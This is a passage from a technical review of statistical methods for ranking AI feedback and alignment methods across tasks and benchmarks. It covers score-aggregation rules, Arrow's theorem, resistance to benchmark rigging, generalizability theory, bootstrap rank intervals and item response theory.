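The rule for combining tasks does not always change the winner. In Karouzos and colleagues' source-only results for Llama, DPO comes first of the six methods by mean, median, mean rank and worst-task score. Second place depends on the rule, because KTO has a higher mean than GRPO (63.0 to 59.6), but GRPO has a slightly higher median and a better worst-task score (54.9 to 51.1).

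Leaderboards of finished models show the same effect. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Long Context* (2025) ranked eleven models by their mean score on five tests with very long inputs. If it had used mean rank instead, GPT-4.1 would still have come first, but GPT-4.1 mini, which came second, and Llama 4 Maverick, which came fifth, would have swapped places.

### How weak methods can change the order at the top

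If two weaker methods are added to the example, A overtakes B under three of the rules, even though the scores of A and B stay the same. The added methods are C, with scores of 80, 45 and 45, and D, with scores of 75, 40 and 40. Both do worse than A on every task.

| Rule | A and B alone | With C and D added |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rank | B leads, 1.33 to 1.67 | A leads, 1.67 to 2.00 |
| Mean win rate | B leads, 6/9 to 3/9 | A leads, 7/9 to 6/9 |
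| Standardised mean | B leads, 0.33 to −0.33 | A leads, 0.72 to 0.39 |

On the first task, C and D both score between A and B, so A now finishes three places above B. On the other two tasks, B still finishes only one place above A. The standardised mean changes for a similar reason. With only A and B, the gap between them is always two standard deviations, whatever its size in points. When C and D are included, the gap is 2.8 standard deviations on the first task and 0.9 on each of the others.

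These three rules violate independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that the order of two methods must depend only on the results of those two. The mean, the median, the worst-task score and pairwise majority all satisfy it. *Better than Average* (2021) points out that Bradley–Terry ratings, which can rank systems from their wins and losses, also violate it. In that paper's data, though, no set of three systems showed the violation once there were more than ten test examples.

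Comparisons of feedback methods can have this problem because researchers choose which baselines to include. Many tables contain several methods closely related to DPO. If those methods share DPO's strengths and weaknesses, as C and D share A's, then whether DPO or PPO has the better mean rank could depend on including them.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule of a certain kind can avoid every such problem. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, restated the theorem for benchmarks, with tasks as the voters and models as the candidates. The same applies to feedback methods. With at least three methods and two tasks, no rule that uses only the ranking on each task can meet all of these conditions:

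- It produces a complete and consistent ranking, whatever the rankings on the individual tasks.
- If one method beats another on every task, it also ranks higher overall.
- The order of two methods depends only on how each task orders those two.
- No single task always decides the result.

Mean rank and mean win rate fail the third condition. Pairwise majority meets it but can fail the first. Suppose three tasks rank methods X, Y and Z in the orders XYZ, YZX and ZXY. Then X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X, each on two of the three tasks. These results form a cycle, so no ranking agrees with all three.

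In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) examined how often cycles occur in practice. They took results on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, from Stanford's HELM collection of benchmarks. The voters were metrics, such as accuracy, running time and output length, instead of tasks. In 51 of the subjects, some set of three metrics produced a cycle. In formal logic, for example, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4, each on two of the three metrics.

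However, that search was meant to find cycles. Across all the tested combinations of metrics and models, most with only a few models, pairwise majority gave a consistent ranking 93.7% of the time, versus 66.6% for random rankings. The figure was 100% for three measures of accuracy but 80.8% for one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency, so cycles are more common when the metrics measure different things. Rankings on different tasks in an alignment benchmark may differ as much as rankings by accuracy and speed do, and a team can check its own score matrix for cycles.

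If there is a cycle, Gordienko and colleagues also recommend first checking whether one model still beats every other. If none does, they shortlist the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. Of 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning results, 40 had a consistent ranking and another 21 had a clear winner. Of the remaining 19, all but one had a shortlist smaller than the full set of models.

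A benchmark that uses actual scores need not meet Arrow's version of the third condition, which allows a rule to use only which method won each task, not by how much. If A's score on the first task fell from 90 to 61, A would still win that task, but its mean would drop below B's, so the mean violates Arrow's version. The mean does satisfy the version that matters in practice, because adding or removing a third method never changes the order of A and B. *Joint aggregation of cardinal and ordinal evaluations* (2021) cites a 1976 proof by Keeney that averaging meets all of Arrow's conditions once ratings replace rankings.

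A method's mean score doesn't depend on which other methods are compared, but using it to rank methods assumes that a point is worth the same on every task. That is doubtful when one task is scored by accuracy and another by win rate against GPT-4. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) notes that differences in scale and difficulty may make it meaningless to compare the sizes of gaps across tests. Zhang and Hardt add that a mean rewards progress on tasks where points are easy to gain. Standardising puts the tasks on a common scale, but it makes each method's score depend on the other methods unless the means and standard deviations come from a fixed reference group.

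### The choice of tasks is a weighting

A more general form of the mean gives each task t a weight w(t), with the weights adding up to 1:

$$A_w(m) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w(t)\,y(m,t)$$

The ordinary mean gives each of the T tasks a weight of 1/T, so the choice of tasks determines how much each kind of task counts. In the example, A beats B only if the first task has a weight of more than 1/7. If the benchmark's designers added five more tasks like the second one, B would have the higher mean.

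In *Benchmark²*, Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested models on fifteen benchmarks, five each for mathematics, general reasoning, and knowledge and understanding. Llama-3.1-70B came eighth of 14 in mathematics, second in general reasoning and third in knowledge. It was fifth overall, but would have tied for second without the mathematics benchmarks. With the other two areas weighted equally, it would overtake Qwen3-8B, which was second overall, only if mathematics made up less than about 10% of the score.

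Tasks with equal weights can also have unequal influence on the mean score. In the 1.5B results from *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, the methods differed far more on GSM8K than on MATH, so GSM8K almost entirely determines the order by mean score. SGRPO comes first, with a mean of 42.3 to SFT's 40.7. Mean rank gives both tests the same influence and puts SFT first. It also puts SimPO above DPO, although DPO led by 10.4 points on GSM8K and trailed by only 0.2 on MATH, a gap well within noise. Using ranks stops one task from dominating, but it can let noise move a method up or down by whole places.

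Zhang and Hardt measured how much such weights can affect the rankings in seven benchmarks that use mean scores. They calculated what would happen if random labels replaced part of a task's answer key. On average, this shrinks all the gaps between models on that task by the same proportion, so it affects the overall ranking as a lower weight would. They searched for the label replacements that would change the ranking most and compared the size of that change with the diversity of the tasks, which is 0 when every task ranks the models identically and close to 1 when the rankings look random.

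Rankings on more diverse benchmarks were less stable, with a correlation of 0.96 between diversity and instability. GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, had a diversity of 0.16, and the search could reverse the order of 11% of model pairs. The Open LLM Leaderboard, which mixes mathematics, science and common sense, had a diversity of 0.82, and the search could reverse 54% of pairs.

Changing positive task weights can reorder the methods only if the tasks rank some of them differently. How much the order changes depends on how far the weights may move. Zhang and Hardt allowed the search to cut a task's weight to 1% or less of its original value, which nearly removes the task from the score. When a weight could fall by at most half, 13% of pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard changed order.

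These changes matter to a team choosing a method, although Zhang and Hardt call them irrelevant because they preserve the order of the models within each task. If a ranking depends heavily on the weights, the methods rank differently across tasks, and the team should set the weights to match its own work. Item response theory can estimate weights from data, but those weights reflect how well questions separate strong models from weak ones, not how much each task matters to the team.

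### How hard each rule is to rig

Public leaderboards also give developers a reason to train on the test tasks. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many tasks a developer would have to train on to move a given model into first place. They assumed that training on a task raises the model's score on that task to 100% and doesn't change its other scores or its competitors' scores.

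The researchers did this for 22 models on MMLU and 4,507 models on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of reasoning tasks. The table gives the median number of tasks across models.

| Rule | MMLU, of 57 subjects | BBH, of 24 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

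An invented example shows why the mean is much easier to rig than the win rate. If a model trails the leader by an average of 15 points on 57 subjects, it is 855 points behind in total. Training that raises its score on a subject from 45% to 100% gains 55 points, so it can catch up by doing this on 16 subjects. If the leader beats 90% of models on a typical subject and the other model beats 50%, the gap in win rate is 40 points per subject, or 2,280 in total. Taking first place on a subject gains the trailing model 50 points, so it needs first place on 46 subjects, about 80% of them, to catch up.

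These medians describe a middling model, and a developer whose model is already near the top has a better chance of cheating successfully. On MMLU, training on five subjects or fewer would put 14% of the models first under the mean, against 5% under both the win rate and pairwise majority. With 22 models, 5% is only the model already in first place. On BBH, the shares were about 1% under the mean, 0.5% under the win rate and 0.3% under pairwise majority. The win rate's large advantage over pairwise majority therefore disappears for models close to the top.

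The assumptions favour the cheating developer, since in practice training on test data may raise scores less than assumed and may harm performance elsewhere. They also exclude rigging by adding models to the comparison, to which the win rate is especially vulnerable. In the earlier example, A's developer could overtake B by entering C and D, without training on any test. Gordienko and colleagues note that HELM originally used win rates, but its 2025 Capabilities leaderboard used mean scores because win rates depend on which models are compared and can change greatly when scores change slightly.

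The win rate is hard to rig largely because it ignores the size of a lead. That also makes it less useful to a team deciding whether a better method is worth a higher training cost, since the team needs to know how much better the method is. A team that privately compares feedback methods on its own tasks has little reason to worry about rigging.

### When one failure is unacceptable

An average lets a good result on one task make up for a bad result on another. A team may accept that trade between chat and coding, but not when the bad result is, say, revealing patients' records.

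*Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) covered ten kinds of safety risk. The six best models each averaged above 83%, but none of them responded safely to most of the prompts about privacy and impersonation. A model could even score 0% on one of ten tests and still average 84.6% if it scored 94% on the other nine.

An average can also combine results that mean different things. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a test of AI agents that included malicious requests, harmless tasks with hidden malicious instructions, and entirely harmless tasks. The overall pass rate was extremely hard to interpret, and the paper recommends examining the pass rate for each type of risk separately.

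The worst-task score prevents a strong result from hiding a weak one, but it depends only on each method's lowest score. If every method scores lowest on privacy, the ranking reflects privacy alone, even if one method is much better at everything else. Like the mean, the worst-task score is meaningful only if scores on different tasks are comparable.

A threshold is often more suitable. The team sets a minimum score for each critical task, removes any method that falls short, and ranks the rest by their mean or another rule. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for testing the advice language models give in industrial settings, works this way. A system must pass safety checks before it receives a score for usefulness, and a plausible explanation cannot make up for an unsafe recommendation. The invented scores below show the effect.

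| Method | Chat | Code | Safety | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 82 | 70 | 85 | 79.0 |
| F | 70 | 62 | 99 | 77.0 |
| G | 66 | 60 | 98 | 74.7 |

E has the highest mean score, but if the team requires at least 95% on safety, E is eliminated and F wins. Such a threshold rejects a method that scores 94.9% and accepts one that scores 95.1%, though the difference hardly matters. Strict thresholds also require large tests. To be 95% confident that a method fails on fewer than 1% of prompts, a team needs to test about 300 randomly chosen prompts with no failures.

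A team that cannot agree on thresholds or weights can use a partial order, which ranks some pairs of methods and leaves others unranked. The simplest kind ranks one method above another only if the first is at least as good on every task and better on at least one. Here F ranks above G, but E and F are unranked relative to each other because E is better at chat and code while F is safer. In the earlier example, A ranks above C and C above D, but B cannot be ranked against any of them.

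This rule avoids the conflict in Arrow's theorem by giving up a complete ranking. It also needs no common scale, because it never compares a gap on one task with a gap on another. But it becomes less informative as the number of tasks grows. If two methods are equally likely to win each of ten tasks, independently, the chance that one of them wins all ten is 0.2%. A partial order is most useful for ruling out methods like G, D and C. The team still has to decide how much chat or coding performance it would give up for safety.

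## How far a ranking can be trusted beyond the tasks tested

Every rule for combining scores uses only results from the tasks someone happened to test, but a team usually wants to know whether the leading method would still lead on other tasks or with another base model. Generalizability theory is a way to estimate how much of the difference between methods' averages would persist under such changes. The psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set it out in a 1972 book on measuring behaviour, and researchers now use it to check AI leaderboards.

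### Signal and error

The researcher first decides what to rank, known as the object of measurement. In a comparison of alignment methods, this is the feedback method. The researcher then lists the conditions that the conclusion should hold across, such as tasks, base models and random seeds, and treats the tasks and base models in the study as samples from larger populations.

Each source of variation has a variance component. The method component is the variance of the methods' true averages across the populations of tasks and base models. The method-by-task component is large when a method's advantage changes a lot from one task to another, and the method-by-base-model component works the same way for base models. The residual contains everything else, including noise and three-way interactions.

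Tasks also vary in general difficulty, which cancels out of a comparison only if all the methods face the same tasks. If one task is 20 points harder than average, every method loses 20 points on it and the gaps stay the same. An interaction does not cancel, so if the task suits DPO better than PPO by 6 points, including it among ten tasks raises DPO's average by 0.6 points relative to PPO's. Difficulty can still change the ranking on a leaderboard where developers choose which tests to run. It also matters when a team compares scores with a fixed threshold such as 95%, since a harder set of safety prompts can push every method below it.

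Suppose a study tests every method on the same n_t tasks with each of n_b base models. The generalizability coefficient is

$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_m}{\sigma^2_m + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{mt}}{n_t} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{mb}}{n_b} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_e}{n_t n_b}}$$

where σ²_m is the method component, σ²_mt the method-by-task component, σ²_mb the method-by-base-model component and σ²_e the residual. Averaging over more tasks shrinks the method-by-task term, and averaging over more base models shrinks the method-by-base-model term.

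G runs from 0 to 1. If two teams ran the same design with different tasks and base models, G is the correlation we would expect between their average scores. If the averages and errors are roughly normal, the chance that a study puts two randomly chosen methods in the right order is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin\sqrt{G}}{\pi}$$

With G = 0 this is a coin toss, and with G = 0.8 it is about 85%.

### More tasks or more base models

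To illustrate how the design affects G, suppose the method variance is 4, the method-by-task variance 9, the method-by-base-model variance 6 and the residual variance 3, all in squared percentage points. These values do not come from any study.

| Design | Error variance | G | Chance of ordering two methods correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten tasks, one base model | 0.9 + 6 + 0.3 = 7.2 | 0.36 | 70% |
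| Twenty tasks, one base model | 0.45 + 6 + 0.15 = 6.6 | 0.38 | 71% |
| Unlimited tasks, one base model | 6 | 0.40 | 72% |
| Five tasks on each of four base models | 1.8 + 1.5 + 0.15 = 3.45 | 0.54 | 76% |

Adding tasks does not reduce the 6 points of method-by-base-model variance if the study uses only one base model. Twenty tasks on one base model and five tasks on four base models both fill twenty cells per method, but the second design is much more informative. If the tasks are evaluation tasks, it also requires more training, because each method needs four training runs instead of one. If they are training tasks, both designs take twenty runs per method. Giving each base model its own five tasks would raise G further, to 0.66, as long as all methods share tasks within each base model.

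The right value of G also depends on the team's plans because, as *AI Cartography* (2026) explains, the decision being made determines which variance counts as true and which as error. A team that has already chosen the study's base model wants a ranking of methods on that model, so the method-by-base-model variance counts as true variance. With ten tasks, G is then 10/(10 + 1.2), or 0.89, which makes the ranking reliable for this team. The same scores give an unreliable ranking for a team with another base model.

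G describes the average over the tasks, so the ranking could still reverse on a single new task even if G is close to 1.

Random seeds affect the formula differently for evaluation tasks and training tasks. When a researcher trains a model once and tests it on ten evaluation tasks, a lucky run can raise all ten scores, so adding tasks doesn't average out the luck. With one run per method and base model, the formula counts seed variance as part of the method-by-base-model component. If 2 of the 6 points in the example were seed variance, three training runs per method would raise G from 0.36 to about 0.41 on ten tasks. When the tasks are training tasks, each cell has its own run, so adding tasks also averages out the luck.

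### What a study of AI agents found

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) applied this theory to 30,859 runs of AI agents on 22 benchmarks. An agent is a language model plus a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and turns its output into actions. The study ranks models rather than alignment methods. Nearly all the runs came from the nine benchmarks in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which cover 54 models and 13 scaffolds. The study used the other 13, from a collection called the Harbor Index, to check one of its results.

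Each run either solved its task or failed. Hardy and colleagues modelled the log-odds of success as a sum of effects for the task, the model, the scaffold and each pair of these. They assumed the effects of each kind were normally distributed and estimated the variance for each kind. Their analysis was Bayesian, meaning they started with a broad range of plausible values for each variance and used the data to narrow that range. This suits leaderboards with many missing combinations, because the reliability estimates reflect the remaining uncertainty.

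| Benchmark | Tasks | Scaffolds | Reliability for model–scaffold pairs | Reliability for models | Models, with unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 33 | 2 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 3 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| GAIA | 165 | 2 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 | 2 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |
| SciCode | 65 | 3 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
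| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | 2 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 2 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| τ-bench Airline | 50 | 3 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| USACO | 307 | 2 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |

The benchmarks rank fixed pairs of model and scaffold very reliably, with coefficients from 0.935 to 0.994. For the underlying models, the coefficients range from 0.148 to 0.841. The difference comes from what is being ranked. A model that does well only with a particular scaffold makes that pair strong, but it may lose its advantage with another scaffold.

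Adding unlimited tasks of the same kind would raise the reliability for models most on τ-bench Airline, by 0.097. Online-Mind2Web already has 300 tasks, and more would add only 0.005. With two scaffolds, its reliability cannot exceed 0.153 however many tasks are added, which implies that the model-by-scaffold variance is about eleven times the model variance. Reaching a reliability of 0.75 on Online-Mind2Web would take about 33 scaffolds, even with unlimited tasks.

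Testing on more benchmarks helped much more. With the total number of tasks held fixed, spreading them over all nine benchmarks raised the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. This increase follows from the estimated variance components, which in squared log-odds are about 0.61 for models, 0.27 for model-by-benchmark, 0.13 for model-by-scaffold and 0.30 for the three-way interaction. With one benchmark, one scaffold and many tasks, reliability is about 0.61/(0.61 + 0.27 + 0.13 + 0.30), or 0.46. Using nine benchmarks divides the 0.27 and the 0.30 by nine, which gives 0.76. These results differ slightly from the published figures, mostly because this calculation leaves out task-level error. The Harbor Index data showed the same pattern.

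Broad testing can also be cheaper. Running all nine benchmarks in full cost more than $47,000, while running about 14 tasks from each would cost $8,144 and give a projected reliability of about 0.71. As a check, Hardy and colleagues repeatedly drew 15 tasks per benchmark at random. These rankings had an average correlation of 0.93 with the full ranking, although the top model changed in about a sixth of the draws. This check somewhat overstates the agreement because the full data include the sampled tasks.

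The reliability estimates for individual benchmarks are very uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. For instance, Hardy and colleagues estimated how well two scaffolds would agree in ranking the same models on the same tasks. For Online-Mind2Web, the estimate was 0.151, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577. Reliability also depends on which models are compared. If the models are nearly equal in ability, the variance between them is small and reliability is low, even on a well-made benchmark. Scores were harder to reproduce than rankings because differences in task difficulty count as error when reproducing scores. For several benchmarks, the reliability of the scores was near zero.

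The same analysis applies to alignment methods if the feedback method replaces the model as the object, and the base model, task and seed become the conditions. The base model plays a similar role to the scaffold, since a method may work well with some base models and badly with others. The coefficients do not carry over, because methods may vary more or less across base models than language models do across scaffolds. Still, the large change in DPO's rank between Llama and OLMo in Karouzos and colleagues' experiments gives some reason to expect a sizeable method-by-base-model component.

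### Variance estimates from small studies

A team could estimate the components from a published score matrix, but most are too small to give precise estimates. For example, the source-only results with Llama from Karouzos and colleagues cover five feedback methods and four tests. Analysis of variance gives a method component of about 16 and a combined component for interaction and noise of about 95. For an average over the four tests, G is then 0.40, but its 95% interval runs from zero to 0.93, so the ranking could be worthless or very good. The interval also assumes that the four tests are a random sample and that the interaction is equally large on each, although the methods differed much more on summaries than on answers. These results apply only to Llama, because a single base model provides no estimate of the method-by-base-model component.

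*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) had the same problem despite its larger design. It tested models on four safety benchmarks with four scaffolds and estimated a coefficient of 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. It concluded that the data could not support using a single safety score in deployment decisions. The model-by-benchmark interaction accounted for about 59% of the random variance.

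Adding tasks would not solve this if the number of methods stayed small. Even with the exact averages of five methods, the 95% interval for the variance between methods would run from about a third of the estimate to eight times the estimate. Some estimates also come out negative, which is impossible for a true variance. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) sets negative estimates to zero and explains that the design could not separate those effects from noise. A zero in a variance table is therefore weak evidence that methods don't interact with tasks or base models.

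### How much scores change between training runs

Only studies that repeated training can estimate the seed component, and these found very different amounts of variation. In *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), DPO's scores had a standard deviation of only 0.3 to 0.5 points over three seeds. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained models on code with reinforcement learning and found standard deviations below 0.5 points for a 32-billion-parameter model and 0.7 to 1.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter one. Its three training variants ranked in the same order with every seed.

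Other studies found more variation between repeated runs. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) reports standard deviations of 1.1 to 2.3 points across five seeds for GRPO on two maths tests, using models from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model three times with the same recipe, and the results spanned 7.7 points, which was more than the effect of any change to the data or recipe in the study.

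Estimates of the variation between seeds are imprecise too. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* reports a standard deviation for DPO's GSM8K scores at 1.5 billion parameters of 0.61 points in one experiment with three seeds and 2.27 points in another with five. These figures are compatible, because with three seeds the 95% interval for a standard deviation runs from about half the estimate to six times it. A researcher who took 0.61 as the true value would be far too confident about small gaps between methods.

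Seed variation can also depend on the task. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) had AI agents improve a small language model, repeating the process with three seeds. For the final models from one agent, OpenAI's Codex, the standard deviation was 0.7 points on medical questions and 6.9 on code. A researcher who assumed the same noise for every task could mistake a lucky run on code for evidence that the method suits code.

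Using the same seeds for every method can remove some of this noise. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) trained GRPO and its new method, VEPO, with the same three seeds and averaged the scores over six maths benchmarks. At 1.5 billion parameters, the standard deviation across seeds was 0.46 points for GRPO and 0.60 for VEPO. If the runs were independent, the gap between the methods would have a standard deviation of about 0.76 points. But VEPO's lead on the three seeds was 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points, a standard deviation of 0.17. Some of the random variation apparently affected both methods equally and so cancelled out of the difference between their scores, as task difficulty does, though three seeds are too few to be sure.

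Some variation in scores comes from testing alone. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models 20 times each, without retraining them, and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. The variation was largest on small tests such as AIME 2024, which has 30 questions. Sampling more answers per question reduces this variation and takes far less compute than retraining, but it cannot replace repeated training. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, accepts a single seed for some measurements, such as training speed over repeated batches, but not for a 2-point gain in accuracy.

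### Rank intervals from resampling

A rank interval gives the range of positions a method could plausibly hold. Researchers usually calculate it with the bootstrap, which treats the data as if they were the population they came from. For a matrix with twenty tasks, a researcher draws twenty tasks at random with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. The researcher averages each method's scores over the drawn tasks, ranks the methods, and repeats this thousands of times. A method's interval is the middle 95% of its ranks. Each draw has to use the same tasks for every method, so that task difficulty cancels when the methods are compared.

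The interval covers only the kind of variation that the researcher resamples:

- *PaintBench* (2026) resamples the problems within each task and keeps the list of tasks fixed. Its intervals show how scores would change with other problems, but not with other tasks.
- *AgentHPOBench* (2026) averages over three seeds and then resamples tasks. Its intervals cover the choice of tasks, and it reports the variation between runs separately.
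- *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) resamples coding problems and then the repeated runs on each problem. Only 3 of 15 neighbouring pairs of models were clearly separated, and the top model came first in 57% of the resamples.

None of these procedures retrains a model on new data or changes the base model. Resampling base models is possible in principle but uninformative when there are only two, because every resample is drawn from the same two.

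In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) calculated rank intervals for 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. Two entries tied for first place with scores of 79.2%, and both had 80% intervals from first to sixth. The data could not settle the order within a leading group of 13 entries, which grew to 24 with 95% intervals. All 500 problems are of one kind, so in a table of alignment methods by task, this would be the uncertainty within a single task's column.

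By one estimate, luck raised the leaders' scores on this benchmark by about 0.9 points. In 2025 the record rose 13 times, and 7 of those gains were smaller than 0.9 points. Reporting the best of several training settings creates the same kind of bias. This bias would also exaggerate the winning method's score in a comparison of DPO, KTO and GRPO.

The ordinary bootstrap works badly when methods are truly tied, because it treats the observed gap between them as real. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) found that bootstrap rank intervals contained the true ranks only 66% of the time in simulations with ties. To reduce this error, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues draw 268 problems instead of the benchmark's full 500, which makes chance differences larger relative to the observed gaps. Neuhof and Benjamini instead test every pair of models on the same questions and correct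 for the number of tests. If two of eight methods are significantly better than KTO and three are significantly worse, its interval runs from third to fifth. Intervals built this way contained the true ranks 98% of the time in the same simulations.

A team that only wants to compare two methods should calculate an interval for the difference between them. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) warns that two methods can differ significantly even when their separate 95% intervals overlap.

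Intervals for an average are also little help in predicting a model's rank on a new task, so Neuhof and Benjamini calculate a prediction interval that should contain that rank. They take the model's rank interval on each tested task, then use a low quantile of the lower ends and a high quantile of the upper ends as the limits. In their simulations, adding tasks did not narrow these prediction intervals, because it does not reduce the real variation in a model's rank between tasks.

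The method assumes that the new task comes from the same population as the tested ones, and it needs many tasks to give a strong guarantee. With 95% intervals for the individual tasks, ten tasks can support a guarantee of at most about 77%, unless the interval includes every rank. A 90% guarantee requires at least 39 tasks, more than any of the earlier comparisons of feedback methods used.

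## Item response theory: estimating ability and task difficulty together

Item response theory (IRT) models individual answers, whereas generalizability theory works with average scores. IRT treats each trained language model as a test taker and each question or prompt as an item, and it estimates the test takers' abilities and the items' properties from the same data. Psychologists developed it for exams, and AI researchers now use it to rank models, shorten benchmarks and find faulty questions. However, the standard form of IRT assumes that crossovers do not happen, which seriously limits its use for comparing feedback methods.

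### From the Rasch model to the two-parameter model

The simplest IRT model comes from the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, who published it in 1960. It gives each test taker an ability θ and each item a difficulty b, and the probability of a right answer is

$$P = \sigma(\theta - b)$$

The Rasch model has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, with the item's difficulty in place of the second answer's reward. A test taker whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of a right answer, and one whose ability is 1 above the difficulty has a 73% chance. The log-odds of two test takers differ by the same amount on every item, so the model assumes there is no method-by-task interaction in log-odds.

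Real items are less uniform. An ambiguous question may hardly separate strong models from weak ones, while a well-made question separates them sharply. The two-parameter model therefore gives each item a discrimination a as well:

$$P = \sigma(a(\theta - b))$$

Suppose method A has ability 1, method B has ability 0, and an item has difficulty 0.5 and discrimination 2. A's chance of a right answer is σ(2 × 0.5), or 73%, and B's is σ(2 × (−0.5)), or 27%. On a second item with the same difficulty but a discrimination of 0.5, the chances are 56% and 44%. The same difference in ability produces a gap of 46 percentage points on the first item and 12 on the second.

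Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted the two-parameter model to the answers of up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks, counting a safe answer as a right one. Discriminations varied about tenfold within every benchmark, and statistical tests rejected the Rasch model on all eight. Some researchers add two more parameters to each item, a floor c for lucky guesses and a ceiling d for the best success rate that any ability can reach:

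$$P = c + (d - c)\,\sigma(a(\theta - b))$$

### Estimating both from one table

The data are a table of ones and zeros, with a row for each test taker and a column for each item. Nobody knows the abilities or the difficulties beforehand. One solution is to alternate, as Takayama and Shimizu (2026) do in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*. The program starts with rough guesses. It holds the items fixed and finds the abilities that make the observed answers most probable, then holds the abilities fixed and does the same for the items, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. At each step it maximises

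$$\sum \left[\, y \log P + (1 - y)\log(1 - P) \,\right]$$

over all cells of the table, where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

When the item parameters are fixed, the best ability estimate in the two-parameter model depends only on the sum of the discriminations of the items answered correctly. Two test takers with the same number of right answers can therefore get different ability estimates. Suppose three items have difficulty 0 and discriminations of 2, 1 and 0.5. A test taker who gets the first two right has an estimated ability of 1.35, while one who gets the last two right has an estimated ability of −0.19. The Rasch model would give them equal estimates.

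The scale is arbitrary. Adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged, and so does doubling both and halving the discriminations. Researchers usually fix the scale by giving the test takers a mean ability of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An ability of 1 then means only that a model is one standard deviation above the average of the models in the study.

Some items also have no finite estimates. If every test taker gets an item right, its estimated difficulty falls without limit. If an item perfectly separates stronger test takers from weaker ones, its estimated discrimination grows without limit. A prior, an assumption about plausible values, prevents this. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested how much a prior helps. They split their models into two halves and used the first to choose the 25 most discriminating items. On AdvBench, a set of harmful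 requests, those items kept 28% of their estimated discrimination in the second half without a prior and 68% with one.

Right-or-wrong scoring also discards information. If one language model gives the correct option a probability of 0.55 and another gives it 0.95, both usually count as right. Takayama and Shimizu used a two-parameter model that accepts both right-or-wrong records and fractional responses, where a fractional response is the probability given to the correct option. In their simulations, test takers with fractional responses improved the item estimates more than the same number with right-or-wrong records. Adding right-or-wrong records to an already precise fractional sample could make the estimates worse, because the model weighted all observations equally.

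When responses are fractional, a feedback method could make a model more confident without changing which option it prefers, and this could be miscounted as a change in ability. Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, partly avoid this error by estimating each language model's confidence as a separate parameter. Their statistical model covers all the answer options, and the wrong answers alone reproduced the ranking of 189 language models with a correlation of 0.94.

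### Why one ability rules out crossovers

In the two-parameter model, the difference in log-odds between methods A and B on an item is

$$a(\theta_A - b) - a(\theta_B - b) = a(\theta_A - \theta_B)$$

The difficulty cancels, so if A has the higher ability and the discrimination is positive, A has the better chance on every item. Its expected score is therefore higher on any set of items, including any task. The gap can grow or shrink from task to task, but it cannot change sign. Adding a floor and a higher ceiling does not alter this.

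The standard model therefore lets the gaps between methods vary from task to task but assumes that their order stays the same. Karouzos and colleagues found that, with Llama, KTO beat GRPO on Reddit summaries but lost to it on news summaries. A one-ability model fitted to those results would give one method the higher ability and attribute the other's lead to chance. More test prompts would make the poor fit easier to notice, but the model would still produce a single order. Because it assumes that order holds on every task, its ranking is not evidence that the leading method is best on all of them.

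The exception is an item with negative discrimination, on which more able test takers do worse. The cause is often a wrong answer key. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used negative discrimination to search for errors in seven benchmarks with 20,986 items. They estimated the abilities of 114 models, then fitted each item twice, once with a ceiling of 1 and once with a ceiling of 0. If the second curve fits better, the chance of matching the answer key falls as ability rises.

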